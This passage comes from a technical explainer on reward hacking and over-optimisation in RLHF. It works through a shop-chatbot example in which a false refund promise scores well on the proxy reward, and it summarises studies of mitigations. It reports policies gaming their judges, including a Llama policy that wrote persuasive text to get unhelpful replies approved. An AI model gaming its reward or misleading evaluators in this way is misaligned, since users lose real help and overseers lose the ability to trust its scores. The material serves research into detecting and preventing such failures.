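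New responses are useful only if their labels are informative. *RLHF Workflow* gets its online labels from a reward model fitted to a fixed dataset. When the policy moves beyond that dataset, the reward model's labels are extrapolations. Online sampling then gives the policy good coverage of the proxy's scores but no new information about r*.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) brought another approach, pessimism, to the theory of preference learning. The developer estimates how uncertain each reward is and trains on a low value from the plausible range. If the reward model scores reply C at 5, but with so little data that the true figure could be as low as 1, pessimistic training uses 1. In the example above, C's share drops from 29 percent to under 1 percent. The method also marks down a rare response that is excellent, until someone collects enough labels to raise the low estimate. In a related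 method, Liu and colleagues (2024) add a loss that makes the policy imitate good responses while it learns from preferences.

Coverage and pessimism control the errors from having too few labels. Both rely on the assumption that enough labels would reveal r*. If thousands of annotators who don't know the shop's terms compare replies A and B, the data cover both replies well and the range of plausible rewards is narrow but centred on the wrong value. A model trained with pessimism would then confidently promise the refund.

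## How the true reward falls while the proxy reward rises

Training a model on an imperfect proxy reward often raises the true reward at first, but the true reward then falls while the proxy keeps rising. This can happen even when the model has only three possible replies.

Suppose a customer asks the electronics shop about headphones that failed after three months. The shop would repair them for free but not refund them. A full answer offers the repair and explains how to get it. A partial answer offers the repair but doesn't explain how to get it. A false promise offers a refund. The reward model scores the full and partial answers correctly but overrates the false promise, which the reference policy rarely produces.

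| | True reward | Proxy reward | Share under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| False promise | 0 | 1.5 | 5% |

The exact solution of the training objective gives the trained policy for any β, the weight on the KL penalty.

| β | Full answer | Partial answer | False promise | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
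| Reference policy | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 54% | 36% | 10% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 24% | 18% | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 4% | 55% | 1.26 | 0.43 |

The full answer's proxy reward is 0.5 higher than the partial answer's, and the false promise's is 0.5 higher than the full answer's. Lowering β therefore raises the odds of the full answer over the partial one, and of the false promise over the full answer, by the same factor. At first the false promise is rare, so most of the probability that the partial answer loses goes to the full answer, and customers benefit. Once few partial answers remain, most of the probability that the false promise gains comes from the full answer. As β approaches zero, the probability that the policy falsely promises the refund approaches 1 and the true reward approaches 0.

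A general rule locates the turn. For the exact solution, differentiating the two averages with respect to 1/β gives

rate of change of E[r*] = Cov(r*, r)

rate of change of E[r] = Var(r)

where the covariance and the variance are those under the current policy. A variance is never negative, so the proxy reward can't fall as the penalty weakens. The true reward rises only while the two rewards are positively correlated among the responses that the policy currently produces. In the example the correlation is 0.38 under the reference policy, reaches zero at a β of about 0.9, and is −0.87 when β is 0.2. A developer who sees only the proxy reward sees steady improvement throughout.

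With best-of-N, the average true reward also rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. With three samples it reaches 0.79, because the samples usually include a full answer and seldom include a false promise. With 16 samples, at least one is a false promise 56 percent of the time, and the average drops to 0.44.

### Definitions of reward hacking

Researchers disagree about what exactly counts as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for a policy's average reward. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

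J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The policies for β = 1 and β = 0.2 in the example are such a pair.

Few proxies are unhackable by this definition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains all policies that choose at random among responses, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A proxy can be hackable even if it never scores a worse response above a better one. Suppose a strict checker gives 1 point to the full answer and 0 to the other two replies. A policy that always gives the partial answer has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. A policy that gives the full answer 10 percent of the time and the false promise 90 percent of the time has a true reward of 0.1 and a proxy reward of 0.1, so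 the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower. This happens because a policy's average reward depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order, and a policy that mixes responses can exploit any difference in spacing between the two rewards.

The theorem does not hold for a finite set of policies. If the shop's model had to pick one of the three replies and always give it, the strict checker would be unhackable. But language models spread their probability over many responses. The theorem also still holds when the set is limited to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

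Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even though training on the proxy would seldom find them. A hackable proxy may also cause no harm in a particular training run. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, so developers have to limit either the possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

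*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that excludes proxies that were never reasonable. For example, training on the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but few people would call that reward hacking. The definition therefore requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which for a language model is normally the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it.

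One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

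The reward model for the headphone replies fits this definition, with a correlation of 0.38 and an optimal policy whose true reward is 0. At β = 0.5 the policy is over-optimised, because its true reward is past its peak. It is not yet reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because its true reward of 0.704 is still slightly above the reference policy's 0.70. At β = 0.2 its true reward is below the reference policy's, so it is reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, and adopts it to prove that the rewards repaired by its method are not hackable.

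### Errors too large for a KL penalty

The false promise in the example gets only 1.5 points, which limits the damage at a moderate β. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what happens if a few responses have enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

How far a policy can raise the proxy reward under a limit on KL divergence from the reference policy depends on the tail of the distribution of proxy scores under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

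The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all responses scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Together, these responses add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of a score above t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

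Suppose the chance P(t) of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average proxy reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above one million to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003. If P(t) is e^(−t) instead, which is not heavy-tailed, raising either chance to the same level as before adds about 10 points and produces a divergence of about 10.

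The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy and very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high proxy reward. These rare responses greatly increase the average proxy reward, but if the true reward has a light tail, its average hardly changes.

The result can be much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit. Both conditions on the error matter. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with true rewards outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for responses inside it. This error is light-tailed and averages zero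 at every level of true reward, but it isn't independent of the true reward because its spread varies. Extreme proxy scores come almost entirely from responses inside the range, since only they have errors, so selecting hard on the proxy ends up with a response whose true reward is at most 1.

To find out which case applies in practice, the team examined two openly released reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and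 add only about 0.02 to the average reward.

These reward models therefore showed no exploit of this kind at a small KL divergence, although nobody can search every possible text. A developer can also remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap creates a different error if very large true rewards exist, as they do for an agent that trades shares. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist within a small KL limit, and training may not find them.

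The finding doesn't explain why over-optimisation occurs with reward models whose scores look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad. The headphone example fits this pattern because its only error is on the worst reply.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in 2022, using their gold reward model in place of people. They wanted formulas that would predict the gold score from the amount of optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score's gain over the starting policy was close to

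best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Both formulas subtract a loss that grows with b from a gain roughly proportional to a. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a larger reward model halves b and leaves a unchanged, the peak gain doubles, and reaching the peak takes four times the KL divergence.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran an experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the outcome well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

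With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and later peaks. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every proxy size, and only *b* fell as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but repeating a small dataset four times did not help.

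A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the reward than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They tested only these two sizes.

The decline can be seen in a single prompt, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten samples, a small proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100 samples, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, it was an answer about potholes that the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge, so individual prompts can differ greatly from the average curve.

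Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then selecting on the proxy raises the true reward by a fixed share of the proxy's rise:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, so the true reward never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the relation between the two scores weakens. For example, longer answers might be better within the range of lengths in the training data but not beyond it.

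KL divergence turned out to be a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same change in gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore little guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

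### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward is of the order of

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing any rewards. The reference policy is blind to the rewards too, so its average reward equals the overall mean. The gain of any policy trained from the comparisons is then at most

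σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof combines two separate limits, one for the divergence and one for the data. For the divergence, a standard inequality says that the average of any quantity under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old one. Applying it to t times the response's reward above the mean, for any positive t, gives

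gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. This explains why gains at first rise with the square root of the divergence, as Gao and colleagues observed.

The amount of data sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about any other response, so the expected reward of any other response is the mean. The policy can at best pick the highest-reward response among those that appear in the data and suit the prompt, and there are at most about 2pM of these. The expected maximum of n independent normal draws grows only as σ√(2 log n), so this limit grows only as σ√(2 log(2pM)).

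A matching construction achieves a gain of the same order as the bound. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking if the labels are exact. The policy then draws a random subset of up to e^K suitable responses and returns the highest-ranked one. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, the construction ranks responses by their share of wins, and the gain has the same order.

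Collecting more data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit by only 37 percent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that the KL limit should grow with log M, so each doubling of the dataset should raise it by only about 0.7.

The theorem limits what any method could achieve, but it doesn't imply that true reward falls. The proxy in its construction is the average true reward given the labels, which is right on average, so optimising it past the useful range would stop helping but would do no harm. The fall comes from the errors of fitted networks, which the theorem does not model.

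#### The experiment and its limits

To test the formula, the team used their 70-billion-parameter gold model to label responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, scored them all, and calculated which ones best-of-N would select, without training a new policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any N. They trained ten proxies of each kind, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested which function of M best described the gains. The table gives the share of variation that each function explains, for proxies trained on noiseless labels and tested with best-of-N.

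| Function of M | Proxy with 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, they don't distinguish √(log M) from log M, although log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Reweighting the samples by the exponential of their proxy score, as the exact solution does, gave much the same pattern as best-of-N.

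The design limits what a developer can conclude from the results. The team used no human labels and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain from a larger M may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels. The team also chose N by looking at the gold score, which a developer training on people's preferences can't do. A developer who picks too large an N gets less true reward than the formula predicts.

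### Limiting the divergence

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the reference policy by using a KL penalty, setting a fixed limit or stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by training a language model on a small reward model and treating a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

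A penalty therefore prevents a collapse, but it may do little else. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty stopped training sooner along the same curve, as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. Under the trained policy, KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref), and chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_ref − 1. If training makes a false promise 11 times as likely, that response's term in the average is log 11, or about 2.4, for KL and 10 for chi-squared. Chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes rare responses that become common much more heavily than KL divergence does.

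Their theorem turns this into a guarantee. With ρ for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and each gain measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

For the headphone replies at β = 1, the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.015, and it actually rises by 0.020. At β = 0.2, the right side is negative, so the formula does not guarantee a rise. In the language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty raised the score to 16.9, a slightly larger gain than with KL, and results varied less across the five training runs.

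To use the guarantee, a developer has to estimate the correlation ρ, which requires reliable measurements of the true reward on a sample of responses. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A developer who measured the correlation on ordinary responses would learn only how cautious to be overall, and could not use it to identify the false promise as the problem.

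In tasks with many steps, small changes in a policy's actions can accumulate. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies that differed only a little from the base policy at each step produced blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for reaching different situations from the base policy, which gave better results than penalising it for taking different actions. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ for a model that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

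### Ensembles, pessimism and fresh labels

A developer can try to make the proxy harder to exploit instead of restraining the policy. An ensemble trains several reward models from different random starting points or on different data, then combines their scores, for example by taking the lowest. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several networks into one, so scoring takes only as much compute as with a single model. Both methods rely on the networks making different mistakes.

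Suppose three reward models agree on the full and partial answers about the headphones but score the false promise at 1.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With the lowest score as the reward and β = 0.2, the policy almost never makes the false promise, and its true reward is 0.96 instead of 0.43. Now suppose all three models learned from annotators who didn't know the shop's terms, and the models score the false promise at 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4. Even the lowest of these is higher than the full answer's score, and the true reward is 0.55, below the reference policy's 0.70.

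Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues write in their subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Taking the lowest of the networks' scores is a simple form of pessimism that uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Because networks often extrapolate differently, disagreement can show that a kind of response was missing from the data, but it can't show an error they all share.

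The developer can address the missing data by pausing training, having people compare the policy's current responses, and fitting a new reward model. In the example, 9.5 percent of random pairs from the reference policy compare a false promise with another reply. The policy for β = 0.5 makes false promises more often, which raises the share to 29 percent, so annotators see this comparison about three times as often.

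Gao and colleagues derived what their formula implies for this method. If the developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each, the gold score after reinforcement learning becomes

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Using four rounds instead of one adds 1.4 · b · d to the true reward, and using 16 adds 2.8 · b · d. The number of rounds does not affect the term with a, which captures the loss to ordinary noise. The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it with new labels, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

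Fresh labels also don't correct an annotator's mistaken belief. An annotator who thinks the shop refunds faulty headphones will confirm the error in each round.

### Steering training away from sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues leave the proxy unchanged and alter how the policy learns from it. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change in the response causes a large jump in the proxy reward. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, such a jump must be an error in the proxy. Training should therefore steer the policy toward regions where the proxy reward is flat.

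Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a second quantity from the average proxy reward J:

maximise J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

The gradient ∇J measures how fast the average reward changes as the network's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty on the gradient's squared length. To apply the penalty with little computation, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. In one set of runs, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

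The researchers acknowledge a gap in their mathematical argument. The argument treats responses as points in a continuous space with distances between them, but text has no obvious measure of distance. They therefore also tested the idea by experiment. During training on a summarisation task, the reward model agreed better with a gold model on the policy's current responses when the gradient was small.

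The table shows how often responses from trained Qwen models beat reference responses on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The team tuned the strength of each method separately for every model size.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
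| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation gave the best result at every size. But GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the results, so the comparison can't reveal errors in that model's preferences.

Reference resets, in the fourth row, replace the frozen reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. According to the exact solution, repeated resets are equivalent to a smaller β. On the summarisation task, however, resets achieved a higher gold score than any fixed β tested. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the path that training takes, since the gradient shrinks late in each interval. The exact solution ignores that path. Resets raised one small model's win rate from 62 to 78 percent but did not improve that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which stayed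 at about 82 percent.

Gradient regularisation also helped when a program computed the reward. On a set of school mathematics problems, the program rewarded a correct answer and the required format. The smallest model solved 52 percent of the test problems after training without restraint, 44 percent with a KL penalty and 56 percent with gradient regularisation. On harder problems, unrestrained training kept improving accuracy on the easiest group after the first 250 steps, but accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4 to 16.2 percent.

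Ackermann and colleagues warn that a proxy could be wrong across broad, flat regions, and that their method might then steer training towards them. They did not see this in their experiments, but the shop's reward model may well have such a region. If annotators liked refund promises, the model will score them highly in almost any wording, so small changes to the reply barely affect the reward.

### Errors that every proxy shares

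Each of these remedies depends on some sign that a score is unreliable: distance from the reference policy, disagreement among reward models, a region with little data, or a sudden jump in reward. A mistake in the labels may produce none of these signs.

The experiments can't show how often this happens, because a gold reward misses errors of this kind. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case a synthetic experiment could make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues did not set an upper limit for comparison by training a language model directly on their large reward model, because they had found that a policy could hack that model too with enough optimisation.

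Finding a shared error requires information that was not used to build the proxy. OpenAI's user trial of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o lacked such information. The shop could get it by having an employee who knows its terms read a random sample of the trained model's replies. At β = 0.2, the employee would find the false promise in more than half of them.

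## How judges and rubrics hold up when a model is trained on them

Developers usually choose a reward model or an LLM judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses. The policy's responses change during training, so this accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the reward model or judge is good to train on.

### Accuracy and training value

In 2024, Frick and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that related reward models' test scores to the results of training on them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* cites that work and two later studies as evidence that test accuracy can poorly predict how well the trained policy performs.

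The exact solution of the training objective shows how a less accurate scorer can train a better policy. In the earlier example of the failed headphones, the reference policy gives the full answer 45 percent of the time, the partial answer 50 percent and the false promise 5 percent. The table compares two invented scorers, each used for training with β = 0.2.

| | Full answer | Partial answer | False promise | Pairs ranked correctly | True reward after training |
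|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| First scorer | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Second scorer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2 of 3 | 0.98 |

The first scorer ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same score to the full answer and the partial one, which together make up 95 percent of the replies. Training on it removes the false promise and then changes the policy very little. The second scorer wrongly scores the false promise above the partial answer, but it scores the full answer far above both, so the policy learns to give the full answer 96 percent of the time.

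Razin and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training is slow when the reward's variance under the current policy is low, however accurate the reward model is. This variance is also the rate at which the average proxy reward rises as the KL penalty weakens. Without the false promise, the first scorer's variance is only about 0.0001. Because the variance depends on what the policy writes, a reward model can suit one policy and not another. GRPO's standardisation partly corrects for low variance, but it also magnifies noise.

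### Verdict-only judges as a training signal

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov compared judges' accuracy with their usefulness in training on a creative writing task. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. The team then had the gold judge label about 21,800 other pairs and used these to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained half of these judges to give only a verdict, using supervised training, and the other half to reason before the verdict, using GRPO.

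At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test more often than the verdict-only judges did. The team then used both kinds of judge to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The team skipped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.

The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. The table shows the Elo lead of the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

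| Policy, parameters | Judge, parameters | Lead of verdict-only judge, Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
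| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, although the interval excludes zero in only five. The average lead of 126 rating points corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Policies trained with verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 points between their peak rating and the end of training, compared with 130 for the others. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating by the judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

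Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy, even as its accuracy rose. The team saved a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250, with 79.2 percent accuracy, produced a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3 percent.

Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge gave the best result. A smaller β also helped. In separate runs with a verdict-only judge, the best gold rating was about 378 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002. The policies in those runs had apparently not reached the point where more optimisation does harm.

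#### Why two equally accurate judges can differ

Part of the explanation may lie in which pairs a judge gets wrong. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability margin for the story that the gold judge prefers, measured relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the training judge gives the same label as the gold judge and −log σ(−βΔ) if it gives the opposite one. Subtracting the gradient of the first loss from the gradient of the second gives

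β · ∇Δ

How a wrong label changes the update therefore depends on ∇Δ, which varies from pair to pair. Ten mistakes that all favour the same feature add up, while ten mistakes on unrelated pairs may push the policy in different directions and do little damage. Two judges with the same error rate can also give inconsistent verdicts on different pairs when the order of the responses changes, so training with each judge skips different pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure the gradients.

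#### Limits of the comparison

The experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the judges' training method changed along with their format. The reasoning judges might have done better with a different method. The gold judge was a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained with supervised learning, so it and the verdict-only judges may share preferences that people don't have.

A follow-up with another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, was inconclusive. The judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies in two of the settings and preferred the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of them (52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 42 to 63 percent). Repetitive writing also received high gold ratings. In one of the two settings, 94 percent of the verdict-only policy's stories opened with the same line.

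### Reasoning judges as a training signal

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, the openly released OpenAI reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores. The verdict-only judges learned to output the score directly, while the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

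The team used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained with a verdict-only judge eventually hacked it, getting near-perfect scores from that judge and low scores from the gold judge. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed its fall, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

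Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict these outcomes. The table reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Low |
| Verdict-only, 14 billion, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
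| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

The smaller of the two successful judges had the lowest agreement in the table. When the team trained judges on shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, the policies trained with those judges generally did worse. Running the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy.

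The high gold scores were misleading, however. When the researchers read responses from the Llama policy with the best results, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks users asked for. In more than 100 examples, it consistently wrote text that persuaded the judge to approve an unhelpful response. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

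The responses also misled a judge that had played no part in training, so benchmark results alone would have made the training look very successful. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared responses. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2 percent.

### How far the two studies conflict

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained explain much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone. When Liu and colleagues did the same, the policies hacked those judges much as they hacked the verdict-only ones. The reasoning judges that led to high gold scores had first been trained on the gold judge's reasoning, but the gold judge in the creative-writing study produced no reasoning.

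Verdict-only judges failed badly in one study and held up fairly well in the other. The studies used different tasks and training algorithms. Liu and colleagues also ran most of their training without a KL penalty and for more steps (1,200 compared with about 460), so their policies may have had more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses. Comparing pairs instead of scoring single responses probably doesn't explain the different results, because Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated part of their experiment with judges that compared pairs.

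In both studies, the format that gave higher gold scores was also the gold judge's format. A training judge that resembles the gold judge may make the same errors, so a policy that exploits those errors can get high scores from both. The Llama policy's responses show that this can happen. Both studies used models to rate the trained policies, so neither shows which kind of judge leads to responses that people would prefer.

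### Ties and the quality of judgments

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared two ways for a judge to score each criterion of a rubric, either as true or false or with a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions with each of two judges, then had gpt-oss-120b score the results on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons.

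Ratings lowered the share of tied pairs of responses in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject that the researchers examined. If six of eight responses to a prompt score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, and GRPO gets no information about which of those six responses is best. Ratings led to a higher test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false answers. When the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, gave ratings, it agreed with the majority verdict of three larger models less often than when it answered true or false, in all four combinations. Yet policies trained on its ratings did better than those trained on its true-or-false answers in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores seem to have helped more than the loss of accuracy hurt, as expected from the argument about reward variance. The gains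 were modest. The largest for this judge was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a set of research questions. The judge and the model that scored the tests also come from the same family, which could favour these policies.

The order of the judge's verdict and explanation also mattered, and putting the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the explanation comes first, a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict to match.

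### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

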